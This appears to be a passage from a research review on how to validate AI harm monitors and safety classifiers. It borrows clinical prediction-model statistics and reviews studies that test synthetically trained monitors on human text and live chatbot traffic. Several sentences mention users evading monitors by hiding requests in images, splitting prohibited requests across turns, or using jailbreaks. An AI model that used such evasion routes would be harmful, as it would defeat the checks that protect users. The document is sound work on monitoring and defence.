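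An operator should first write down which product, languages and users the monitor will cover, and at what point in a conversation it will run. The test data should match that description. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a British health study that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model on that data leaves it uncertain how well the model works for anyone younger or older. For a chatbot, a convenient but unrepresentative dataset might be conversations that users have reported, or those of the company's own staff.

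The operator should then apply the monitor exactly as it will run, without refitting it to the new data. For a prompted language model, this means using the same model version, policy wording and rule for shortening long conversations. Moons and colleagues also ask whether each input would be available when the model has to make its prediction. If a monitor is supposed to stop a reply halfway through, testing it on complete replies makes the task too easy.

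The simplest sample is a random one from all eligible traffic. Moons and colleagues ask for test data that keep the natural proportions, even when the monitor's training set is balanced. An operator can still oversample some kinds of conversation if it knows each conversation's chance of selection and adjusts the results accordingly.

The test will exclude some conversations, and the report should include the number. The second version of the Epic sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as misses, the model's sensitivity there would fall from 60% to about 42%. A monitor might similarly be unable to score images or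 very long files, and users could learn to hide their requests in them.

Ideally, the sample comes from a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores live traffic but nobody acts on its decisions. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic model this way. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff saw the alerts, which may have prompted some doctors to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could increase the chance that it was counted as correct. The effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version came in.

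When a live monitor blocks a reply, nobody can see what the chatbot would have answered. Switching off all protection for a test would expose people to harm. An operator can instead keep its existing monitor active and run the new one alongside it without letting it block anything, although the existing monitor will still cut some conversations short.

### Fixing the threshold and blinding the reviewers

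The operator should choose the threshold before anyone sees the labels. Otherwise the operator may pick the threshold that works best on this sample, and the error rates will probably be worse on the next one. Riley and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with clinical experts and patients, or choosing a range if no single value suits everyone. Wong and colleagues looked up thresholds for each health system. These are useful for comparing the systems, but they do not show how one system's threshold would have performed in another.

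Reviewers then label the sample according to the written policy. Moons and colleagues ask whether the people who determined the outcome did so without knowing the model's inputs. Reviewers checking a harm monitor can't avoid knowing them, because they have to read the same conversation. The operator can still hide the score, the flag and the reason the conversation was selected. The operator should also mix flagged and unflagged conversations, since reviewers who get them in separate batches will soon guess which is which.

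When an outcome requires subjective interpretation, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to report the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. Most kinds of harm require such interpretation. A reviewer who doesn't know a dialect, for example, may miss a threat that is obvious to its speakers.

*Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) applies these standards to a related problem by reviewing models that look for signs of suicide risk in people's posts. The reviewers used the *PROBAST+AI* questions, with ChatGPT's help for the preliminary judgements, and rated at least five studies at high overall risk of bias.

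### Calibration

Riley and colleagues recommend reporting discrimination, calibration and, for models that guide decisions, usefulness. They consider sensitivity and the false positive rate less relevant, because a predicted risk can inform a patient without a threshold. These rates matter more for a monitor, which has to flag a conversation or let it pass.

To measure calibration, a developer first converts each predicted probability p to log odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then fits a logistic regression to the labelled conversations:

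logit(P(harmful)) = a + b × logit(p)

Here b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, 91% of conversations scored 0.99 are harmful, and 9% of those scored 0.01 are.

A second regression measures whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. It fixes the slope at 1 and estimates only the intercept:

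logit(P(harmful)) = α + logit(p)

Statisticians call α the calibration intercept or calibration-in-the-large, and it should be 0. A value of −1 means the actual odds of harm are about 37% of the predicted odds. If a monitor was well calibrated on its development data and only the prevalence has changed, α will change but the slope b will remain 1. A slope far from 1 is therefore a sign that correcting for prevalence will not be enough.

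Riley and colleagues show why one measure is not enough. They tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was within about 1% of the model's prediction, but the calibration slope was only 0.72 because the model overestimated risks above 20%. They recommend plotting a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. A common alternative is to sort patients into ten equal groups, but nine of the groups here had predicted risks below 20%, which hid most of the problem. Such groups would be even less useful for a monitor, because if one conversation in 500 is harmful, even the highest-scoring tenth of conversations will be at least 98% harmless.

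A model can also keep its ranking in a new population while its probabilities go badly wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, developed a model to predict which thyroid cancers would resist treatment with radioactive iodine. They fixed its threshold on the training data, then tested it on held-back patients from the same hospital and on patients from another one:

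| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 90 | 122 |
| Patients with resistant cancer | 14 (15.6%) | 18 (14.8%) |
| Average predicted risk | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| AUROC | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Calibration slope | 0.366 | 0.304 |
| Sensitivity | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| False positive rate | 2.6% | 20.2% |

The AUROC hardly changed, and resistant cancer was about equally common in both hospitals. Yet the average predicted risk went from half the true rate to more than one and a half times it, and the false positive rate rose almost eightfold. With a calibration slope of 0.304, a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponded to only a twofold difference in actual odds.

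Tan and colleagues think differences between the two hospitals' patients may have contributed. At the second hospital, 23.8% of patients had a mutation that raises the model's predicted risk, compared with 2.2% of the held-back patients at the first. But the move to a new hospital can't fully explain the poor slope, because the slope was already poor at the first one. Both slopes are also uncertain because there were so few cases.

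A monitor with this problem could still put the most suspicious conversations at the top of a reviewer's list. But if it blocked replies above a fixed score, it might suddenly interrupt far more harmless users. Recalibration may fix the scores, but the operator has to discover the problem first.

### Net benefit, subgroups and repeated tests

A monitor can rank conversations well and still not be worth using. Net benefit weighs its correct flags against its false alarms:

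net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP is the number of false alarms, and n is the number of conversations. The operator chooses t, the lowest probability of harm at which acting on a conversation seems worthwhile.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations, of which 160 are harmful and 840 are false alarms. If the operator is willing to have staff read 20 conversations to find one harmful one, t is 1/20, and each false alarm subtracts 1/19 of what a correct flag adds. The net benefit is then (160 − 840/19)/100,000, or about 116 per 100,000, which is equivalent to catching 116 harmful conversations with no false alarms.

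If a flag automatically suspends the user's account, the operator may want at least one flag in five to be right. Each false alarm then cancels out a quarter of a correct flag, and the net benefit is −50 per 100,000. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero, so the operator should not use this monitor to suspend accounts. It is still useful for selecting conversations to read.

Riley and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit for a range of values of t and comparing it with simple alternatives. One of their examples, a model for breast cancer recurrence, had a positive net benefit for values of t up to 0.79, but below 0.38 it was no better than treating everyone. For a new monitor, a comparison with the monitor already in service is usually more useful.

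Average results can hide large differences between groups. In the patient-level test by Tuttle and colleagues, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of hospital stays without sepsis in the younger group and 32.2% in the older group. Chatbot operators often don't know their users' ages, but they can report results by language, topic, product and conversation length.

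A monitor's performance can also change over time. A new version of the chatbot may write different replies, and it also changes the activations that an activation probe reads, so an old validation may no longer apply.

### When harm is rare

The main practical obstacle is finding enough harmful conversations. If a monitor's sensitivity is about 90%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about

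1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 harmful conversations.

At a prevalence of 0.2%, a random sample needs about 69,000 conversations to contain that many. Reading them at one a minute would take 1,150 hours. At a prevalence of 0.02%, the sample would have to be ten times larger.

Calibration may require even more cases. A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to plot a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024) that the right number depends on the model and the population. For a model that predicts which Covid patients will deteriorate, they calculated that a precise estimate required 149 cases for the AUROC and 408 for the calibration slope.

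They also simulated 100 small validation studies of this model, each with 100 patients, assuming its predictions were perfectly calibrated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. Because 43% of the patients in this example deteriorated, the exact numbers do not apply to rare harms.

An operator can reduce the work by reviewing all flagged conversations, where harm is concentrated, and only a sample of the rest. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 flagged conversations from the earlier example and find the 160 harmful ones. They also read a random 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find one harmful one:

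| | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful conversations found | Weight of each | Estimated harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

The monitor's estimated sensitivity is 160 / (160 + 49.5), or 76%. The reviewers found 161 harmful conversations, and the monitor had flagged 160 of them. The one it missed counts as 49.5 because each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 49.5 conversations in the traffic. Without this weighting, the estimate would be 99%.

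The error in the first figure is called verification bias, which occurs when a test's result affects whose true condition gets checked. If only people with a positive screening test have a biopsy, for example, the test will seem to miss almost no cancers. Wong and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation in their sepsis study. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated.

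The correction works for any sample in which every conversation has a known, non-zero chance of review. Each reviewed conversation gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance, and

sensitivity = total weight of flagged harmful conversations / total weight of all harmful conversations.

The same weights are necessary when calculating the false positive rate, the AUROC and calibration.

Weighting removes the bias, but the 76% estimate is still very uncertain because it depends on a single harmful conversation in the unflagged sample. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed conversations is about 1 to 276, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 37% to 99%. Even if the sample had contained no harmful conversations, up to 0.15% of all unflagged conversations could still be harmful by the rule of three, the 3/n limit used earlier for false alarms. That would mean about 149 missed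 conversations and a sensitivity of 52%.

Labelling errors can also distort the estimated sensitivity. If a reviewer wrongly marked one more unflagged conversation as harmful, it would fall from 76% to 62%. A second reviewer should therefore check the unflagged conversations labelled harmful and a random sample of those labelled harmless, so that the check can add missed cases as well as remove false ones.

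Reviewing unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold can reveal harm that the monitor almost caught. But a monitor trained on synthetic dialogues may give very low scores to kinds of harm that were absent from those dialogues. A different detector, such as an LLM judge or a keyword search, has a better chance of finding these harms.

Suppose an LLM judge picks out 500 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers read all 500 and find 40 harmful ones, then read a random 1,500 of the other 98,500 and find none. The estimated sensitivity is 160/200, or 80%. However, by the rule of three, there could be another 197 harmful conversations among the 98,500, which would lower the sensitivity to 40%. The judge has supplied 40 useful examples of missed harm but has barely narrowed the range of possible sensitivities. To rule out more than 20 further misses, reviewers would have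 to read almost 15,000 random conversations without finding a harmful one.

Net benefit depends only on flagged conversations, so an operator can establish that a monitor is better than having no monitor without knowing how much harm it misses. The operator can also compare two monitors by reviewing every conversation that either of them flags.

### Privacy and consent

All these methods require people to read conversations that users may have thought were private. Collins and colleagues ask researchers to name the ethics committee that approved a study and to state whether participants consented or the committee waived the requirement. The review boards for the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues waived consent because the risk to patients was minimal. Sepsis researchers work mostly with test results and the times of medical orders. The same reasoning may not hold for chatbot transcripts,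 which can contain a confession, a company's source code or intimate details about somebody who has never used the chatbot.

Asking users for permission would respect their wishes but could make the sample unrepresentative. If people who want help with fraud agree half as often as everyone else, fraud will be about half as common in the sample as in real traffic. Weighting the sample can correct this only if the operator knows how consent rates differ between groups, and it cannot replace kinds of conversation that are missing from the sample.

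Removing names and addresses protects users, but it can remove evidence of harm. In a request for help with stalking, the victim's address may be what makes the request clearly harmful. An LLM judge can reduce the number of conversations that people have to read, but its errors affect which ones they see.

In the study by Wong and colleagues, each health system analysed its own records by a common method, and the researchers combined only the results. AI companies could compare monitors in the same way without exchanging transcripts. They could also publish the policy, the sampling probabilities and the counts, so that outsiders could at least check the calculations. Privacy is another reason to calculate the sample size in advance, because a test too small to be conclusive exposes users' conversations for little benefit.

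### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

Some users try to get past a harm monitor. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and an attacker makes 20 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. A random sample of last month's traffic comes mostly from people who were not trying to evade the monitor, and it cannot include a jailbreak that someone invents next week. Operators therefore also need skilled testers to try to defeat the monitor. These adversarial tests cannot replace a random sample, because they are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use.

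Medical researchers can also check some predictions against objective events, such as whether a patient died within 30 days of a heart attack. Other medical outcomes are less clear-cut. For example, automated criteria for sepsis agree imperfectly with doctors who review the records by hand. A monitor, however, is usually checked against a reviewer's opinion of the same text it scored, so validation will not reveal a blind spot that the reviewers share with the training data. Some chatbot harms leave outside evidence, such as a police report about a fraud, but an operator can seldom connect it to a particular conversation.

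A doctor or nurse who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient and decide to do nothing, but a monitor may cut off a reply with nobody there to correct a mistake. If the monitor had the same positive predictive value as the second version of the Epic model, roughly three quarters or more of the replies it cut off would be harmless.

Blocking a reply also affects what the user does next. The user may rephrase the request, give up or switch to a chatbot without a monitor, and a shadow deployment cannot measure any of this. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test whether sepsis alerts saved lives. Accurate flags alone also don't show that blocking replies or displaying a crisis line reduces harm. To test this, an operator could randomly vary its response to flagged conversations, where this is safe, and compare what happens to the users afterwards.

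## Tests on text written by people

Several teams have developed monitors using generated text and then tested them on text that people wrote. This is closer to external validation than testing on held-out synthetic dialogues, but the human text usually differs from the synthetic text in several ways. It may be harder to classify, cover other topics or be labeled under a different definition of harm, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor learned patterns specific to generated text. Some of the "human" test sets also contain text that a language model wrote.

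### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using the probes for high-stakes conversations described earlier. GPT-4o wrote all the training messages. The 6,461 test examples came from six existing datasets, five of which contain text written by people: conversations with a chatbot about harm to others, attempts to provoke harmful answers, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues and mental-health conversations. The sixth contains synthetic records of chatbots using software tools.

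The average AUROC was above 0.91, but the probes did much worse at the kind of threshold an operator would need. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe's positive predictive value would be

0.43 × 0.001 / (0.43 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 4.1%.

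The language model's figure would be 5.2%. But "high-stakes" is broader than "harmful" and includes ordinary requests for medical or financial advice. If 5% of conversations were high-stakes, 69% of the probe's flags would be correct.

McKenzie and colleagues advise against using such probes alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using them as a first filter, with a false positive rate of perhaps 20–40%. The second stage would then process at least a fifth of ordinary traffic, about twice as much as in the two-stage systems described earlier.

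The test conditions probably favoured the monitors. Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes, and the team had discarded the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing what GPT-4o classified as high-stakes. When people labelled some of the examples, their labels largely matched GPT-4o's, sometimes more closely than they matched one another's. This supports the labels on the clear cases but not on the discarded ones. The smallest dataset, of doctor–patient dialogues, has only 43 low-stakes examples, so each false alarm adds 2.3 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

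McKenzie and colleagues also used the synthetic data to fine-tune several language models as monitors. Llama-3.1-8B was among the best monitors by AUROC, while the larger Gemma-3-12B did worse than the probes. The team suspects that it had not tuned Gemma's training settings well enough. Results also varied considerably when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. A developer therefore can't assume that a synthetic dataset that worked for one monitor will work for another.

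Some handwritten examples suggest that the probe sometimes relied on single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the team removed the word "emergency". The team had tried to prevent this by using a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove training messages whose labels could be guessed from telltale words. A dangerous request could also score lower when it followed a harmless one, such as a request to plan three days in Barcelona.

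### When the test is harder for every monitor

One way to tell poor transfer from a harder test is to run the same test sets on a model that wasn't trained on the synthetic data. Mazza and Levi (2026) provide the figures for such a comparison in *BARRED*. They fine-tuned small language models on purely synthetic data to enforce four narrow policies: a ban on revealing employees' GPS coordinates, a required reply when a user repeats the same message three times, a format for research plans, and compliance rules for health content.

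Each policy had a synthetic test set, which a person checked, and a human-curated one. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, before and after fine-tuning:

| Policy | Synthetic test, before | Synthetic test, after | Human-curated test, before | Human-curated test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 60% | 93% | 52% | 96% |
| Employee privacy | 85% | 98% | 70% | 87% |
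| Research plans | 53% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Health compliance | 91% | 99% | 80% | 89% |

Across the four policies, fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 25 points on the synthetic tests and 28 points on the human-curated ones, so almost all of the gain from synthetic training seems to have carried over. On privacy, the fine-tuned model was still 11 points less accurate on the human-curated test than on the synthetic one, but the gap was 15 points before fine-tuning, so the human-curated test was harder to begin with.

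This is good evidence that synthetic training can work, but not that it usually works for harm monitors. The policies are far narrower than, for example, a ban on helping with cybercrime. The human-curated sets have only 112 to 200 examples, so the 87% accuracy on the privacy set has a margin of error of about 6 points. Not all the human-curated text was written by people. A language model produced the research plans, and an annotator then inserted faults into them. Both authors work for Plurai, the company behind the method.

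The method also prompts the generator for examples close to the boundary between allowed and prohibited. One model then writes an argument for the intended label, and the pipeline keeps the example only if every model on a panel of judges agrees. Otherwise, the generator rewrites the example, whereas some other pipelines discard doubtful cases. These steps may be part of why the training transferred so well.

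*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that the health company Verily developed to detect mental-health crises. The filter is a prompted language model, so the synthetic data guided its development but didn't change its weights. Language models generated 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis or abuse, and two clinicians labelled them. The external test used 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from Aegis, a public safety dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Half of these were crises, and two clinicians reviewed the labels and changed 55.

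On the simulated messages, the filter's sensitivity was 99.0% and its specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, was 99.2%. On the Aegis messages, sensitivity was almost the same at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. The study ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages:

| Filter | Sensitivity, simulated | False positive rate, simulated | Sensitivity, Aegis | False positive rate, Aegis |
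|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

The OpenAI filter's false positive rate also rose by about ten percentage points, even though OpenAI hadn't developed it on Verily's simulated messages. The most likely reason is that the harmless Aegis messages were harder to classify. Verily's harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results, which are easy to tell from a crisis. Many of the harmless Aegis messages probably mention self-harm without describing an emergency. NVIDIA's filter did better on Aegis than on the simulated messages, but its training data had included Aegis messages.

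The difference matters a great deal when crises are rare. Nelson and colleagues projected from the simulated data that 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct at a prevalence of 2%. With the Aegis error rates, only 12% of flags would be correct.

A further check may reduce such false alarms. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues report that another safety classifier had a false positive rate of 10.0% on Aegis data. Adding a step they call a pass-gate cut this to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.7%.

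It is unclear whether Verily's external test contains any text from real people in distress. Nelson and colleagues describe the Aegis messages as human data in their methods section, but describe every message in the study as simulated in their limitations section. The test is external because another organisation assembled the data, but it can't show how the filter performs on patients. Clinicians from the research team supplied the reference labels for both datasets, and the lead author labelled messages in both.

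A suicide-prevention classifier from the Canadian AI institute Mila and ROOST, an organisation that supports open-source safety tools, shows a gap in sensitivity instead. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 held-out synthetic examples and a sensitivity of about 89% on a smaller handcrafted set. The handcrafted examples were deliberately indirect or coded, so again the two sets differed in difficulty as well as authorship.

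### When harmful and harmless text come from different sources

A monitor can also get a misleadingly high score if all the harmful test examples come from one source and all the harmless ones from another. This problem affects a test in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a paper on conversations that become harmful gradually, for example when a user splits a prohibited request into innocent-looking questions.

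The synthetic benchmark consists of template-based conversations with eight user messages each. Every kind of harmful conversation has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. CRA-Net, a small network trained on this benchmark, takes a few numbers about each turn as input instead of the words. These include how far the conversation has drifted from its original topic, how much the chatbot has disclosed about named people or organisations, and how long its reply is. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, the AUROC of one version of the network fell from 0.993 to 0.829, so the network had partly learned the original templates.

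For the transfer test, Mishra and colleagues used 750 harmful dialogues and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users had shared. All had three user messages, so monitors could not use the number of messages as a clue. CRA-Net, trained only on the paraphrased synthetic benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.919, and a variant reached 0.929. Mishra and colleagues conclude that this closes the gap between synthetic and real conversations because people wrote the attacks.

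But GPT-4 wrote most of the harmful dialogues, and people wrote no more than the prompts it started from. These dialogues come from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to expand each of 1,400 single harmful prompts from BeaverTails into a three-turn dialogue. The final question refers to something mentioned earlier, using a phrase such as "a person with this condition" instead of "a schizophrenic". The researchers edited prompts by hand only when GPT-4's safety mechanisms interfered. In a check of 50 dialogues, they found 3 in which the last question had changed in meaning or become less aggressive.

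In the transfer test, GPT-4 wrote most of the harmful conversations, and real users wrote all the harmless ones. A classifier that only detected GPT-4's writing style could therefore get a nearly perfect score without recognising any harm.

Another result from the same test suggests that the two sources are easy to tell apart. A weighted sum of three risk signals had an AUROC of 0.063, which means it separated the two groups very well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would give 0.937. Mishra and colleagues attributed the reversal in a smaller version of this comparison to topic drift, because real users change subjects even when they mean no harm. That can't be the whole explanation, because drift alone had an above-chance AUROC of 0.616 in the larger test.

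The signal for information about named people and organisations may be responsible. It had already caused errors in the weighted sum on part of the synthetic benchmark, where the harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and the harmful ones were about invented people, whose names the software detected less often. If ShareGPT users also mention more names than appear in GPT-4's attack dialogues, the signal would be higher for the harmless group.

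CRA-Net receives the same signals, along with others such as reply length, so its high score could also partly reflect the source. Both classes in its training data were synthetic, so the data did not directly link GPT-4's style to harm. But a feature it learned to use for another reason might still differ between GPT-4's dialogues and ShareGPT. Testing this would require harmless conversations that GPT-4 expanded in the same way, and harmful ones from real users. The claim of transfer would be much stronger if CRA-Net still ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones within each source.

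Of the monitors trained on the synthetic benchmark, one seemed to transfer, but a simpler network did no better than chance on the transfer test. This network used the highest value of each feature in a conversation and ignored their order. Its AUROC was 0.799 on the paraphrased benchmark with three kinds of attack and 0.491 on the transfer test.

CRA-Net's threshold did not transfer either. It caught 90% of synthetic attacks but only 20.7% of those in the transfer test, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. In related experiments with about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, thresholds chosen by the same rule flagged 20% of harmless chats with one version of the synthetic benchmark and 80% with another. An operator who relied on the synthetic benchmark could therefore miss most attacks or flag most harmless chats.

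Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.996 on the synthetic benchmark but 0.695 on the transfer test. Nobody had trained Llama Guard on the benchmark, so the gap does not show that synthetic training failed to transfer. The CoSafe dialogues were much harder for it than the benchmark, perhaps because their final questions hide the subject. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, scored 0.997 on the transfer test, so the dialogues are not difficult for every classifier, though its high score could partly reflect the difference in sources.

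### Adding synthetic examples to real ones

Developers who have some real text can use synthetic examples to cover what it lacks. In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2025) compared the topics of Reddit posts about suicide with the risk factors in the psychology literature. Several of these risk factors were rare in the posts, particularly racism and problems affecting marginalised groups. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write examples on those topics and trained classifiers on real, synthetic and combined data.

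Adding the synthetic examples to the real ones raised F1 from 0.87 to 0.91 on real Reddit posts and from 0.70 to 0.90 on synthetic ones. The improvement was five times as large on the synthetic test. Some of that difference may be a real benefit, because the synthetic test covers topics that are rare on Reddit, but some of it probably comes from the classifier learning how GPT-3.5 writes. The low starting score of 0.70 suggests that transfer from real posts to synthetic ones is also difficult.

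The result supports combining real and synthetic data, but not replacing real data with synthetic data. Reddit posts are also a poor substitute for chatbot conversations, because someone writing a post describes their situation to strangers all at once, while a chatbot user may reveal it over several messages or mention it while asking for something else.

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used real chatbot conversations. Fifteen people aged 13 to 21 exported their histories from services such as ChatGPT and Character.ai and chose what to share. The researchers divided 344 conversations into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled 918 (23%) as unsafe. They then generated dialogues for each type of risk, bringing the total to 12,449 exchanges, and trained a classifier on part of the combined data.

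The classifier had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.09 to 0.73 for existing moderation systems. Because about two thirds of the dataset is synthetic, the overall score could be high even if the classifier did poorly on real conversations. If half of all the exchanges were unsafe, only about 15% of the unsafe ones would be real. A classifier that caught 95% of the synthetic unsafe exchanges but only 55% of the real ones would still have an overall sensitivity of 89%, the figure Yu and colleagues report.

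Even separate results for real exchanges wouldn't show how well the classifier detects 25 of the 91 types of risk in the researchers' scheme, because the real logs contain no examples of them. With only 15 participants, a few people's habits could also strongly affect the results. Teenagers may have withheld the conversations that worried them most.

*High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2026) used only synthetic text. Gemini 2.5 wrote first-person descriptions of symptoms to match scores on standard questionnaires. Simple models then predicted the scores from the descriptions, explaining 92% of the variation in depression scores across 351 descriptions. A classifier for suicidal thoughts was wrong about 1% of the time.

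These are the best figures of any study in this section, but they come from the easiest test. Gemini generated text to fit each score, and the models recovered the scores from that text. Moëll and Sand Aronsson acknowledge that their results don't imply the models would work on patients' writing. They propose using synthetic data to develop methods when privacy rules prevent access to real text. This is reasonable, since a developer could use it to compare model designs or find programming errors before asking for access to patients' records.

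### Public chat logs and a product's own traffic

A safety classifier trained on text that people wrote may still work poorly on chatbot conversations. *Opir* (2026) describes earlier work in which toxicity classifiers trained on social media did substantially worse on ToxicChat, whose conversations come from a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot. Chatbot users give instructions and role-play, which people rarely do in forum comments. Synthetic dialogues that resemble chatbot use might therefore be better training data than real social media posts.

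Tweets are an equally doubtful test of such a monitor. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) reports that existing moderation models did well on generated hate speech but poorly on real tweets. Llama Guard, for example, classified a tweet that said "send them back" about immigrants as safe. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting to synthetic data, but its comparison varied the test data, not the training data. The models may have done worse because the tweets were subtler, or because the annotators used a broader definition of hate speech than the models' definition.

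Public logs contain few examples of the rarer harms. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English conversations from WildChat and found only 59 that escalated towards harm according to a moderation system. At that rate, finding the 138 harmful conversations needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity would mean searching about 470,000. A version of CRA-Net trained on the CoSafe dialogues had an AUROC of 1.00 on these 59 conversations and 59 harmless ones, but the number of messages alone gave an AUROC of 0.68. The model's threshold was also at the very top of the scale, and the researchers do not count the test as evidence of transfer.

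Expert role-play can supply more cases of a particular harm. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes mental-health classifiers that Sword Health, a digital health company, tested on conversations role-played by ten licensed clinical psychologists. Psychologists also labelled each turn, which provides a much stronger reference standard than a model's verdict. But psychologists know which signs matter and may express them more clearly than patients would, so role-play can produce cases as clear-cut as a generator's.

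These tests suggest that a monitor developed on synthetic text can learn something useful about human text, but that its error rates on synthetic data poorly predict its error rates elsewhere. The Verily filter kept its sensitivity, but its false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. In the main transfer test, CRA-Net's sensitivity fell from 90% to 20.7% while its false positive rate stayed low. An operator could not have predicted from the synthetic results whether sensitivity or the false positive rate would get worse.

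A public dataset has the same limitation, even if real users wrote every word. Its share of harmful content is usually very different from a product's. Among the tests above where that share is known, it ranged from 23% of YouthSafe's real exchanges to 77% of the conversations in the CRA-Net transfer test. People who try a research demonstration or publish their chats are also unlikely to resemble the customers of a bank's chatbot, who may write in other languages and ask about different things.

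The replies in a public log also come from another chatbot, often an older one, so a monitor that reads replies is tested on answers that its own chatbot might never give. To test an activation probe, a developer can run the old transcript through the new chatbot, but the resulting activations will reflect the other model's replies. Examples from a public dataset may also already be in the monitor's training data, as they were for NVIDIA's filter, or among the texts that the generator imitated, as with ToxicChat and HaloGuard.

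An operator can still use public data to reject a weak monitor with little effort. If a monitor flags a tenth of harmless WildChat conversations, for example, it probably needs more work before launch. But a good result only justifies testing the monitor on the product's own conversations. The Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues used such conversations, but only from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

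## What live deployments have shown

Only the companies that run chatbots can directly measure how a monitor performs on their traffic. Since 2025, a few have published results, mostly flag or refusal rates. These rates put an upper limit on false alarms but are almost no help in estimating how much harm the monitors missed.

### Refusals on Claude

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented monitors trained on synthetic data and run on real traffic. Sharma and colleagues built an early prototype that was very hard to evade, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. To reduce false alarms, they expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. The improved version refused about 1.74% of traffic under the same policy, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both versions were trained on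 synthetic data, so the large difference in refusal rates came from other choices.

Sharma and colleagues ran another version of the classifier, which covered only chemical weapons, on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. Because this was a net increase of only 19 conversations, the true increase could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

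Sharma and colleagues also used the same 5,000 conversations to test three monitors that had no synthetic training, which they built by prompting a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three increased refusals by more than the trained classifiers did. Training on generated conversations therefore didn't make the classifiers unusually prone to false alarms on real ones, though a different prompt or threshold might have changed the ranking.

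Cunningham and colleagues tested a later system in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. An activation probe screened every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. False alarms probably fell, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals, so it leaves out flags on requests Claude would have refused anyway, and the classifier's own flag rate may have been higher. The earlier test also counted conversations instead of queries, and its policy covered only chemical weapons.

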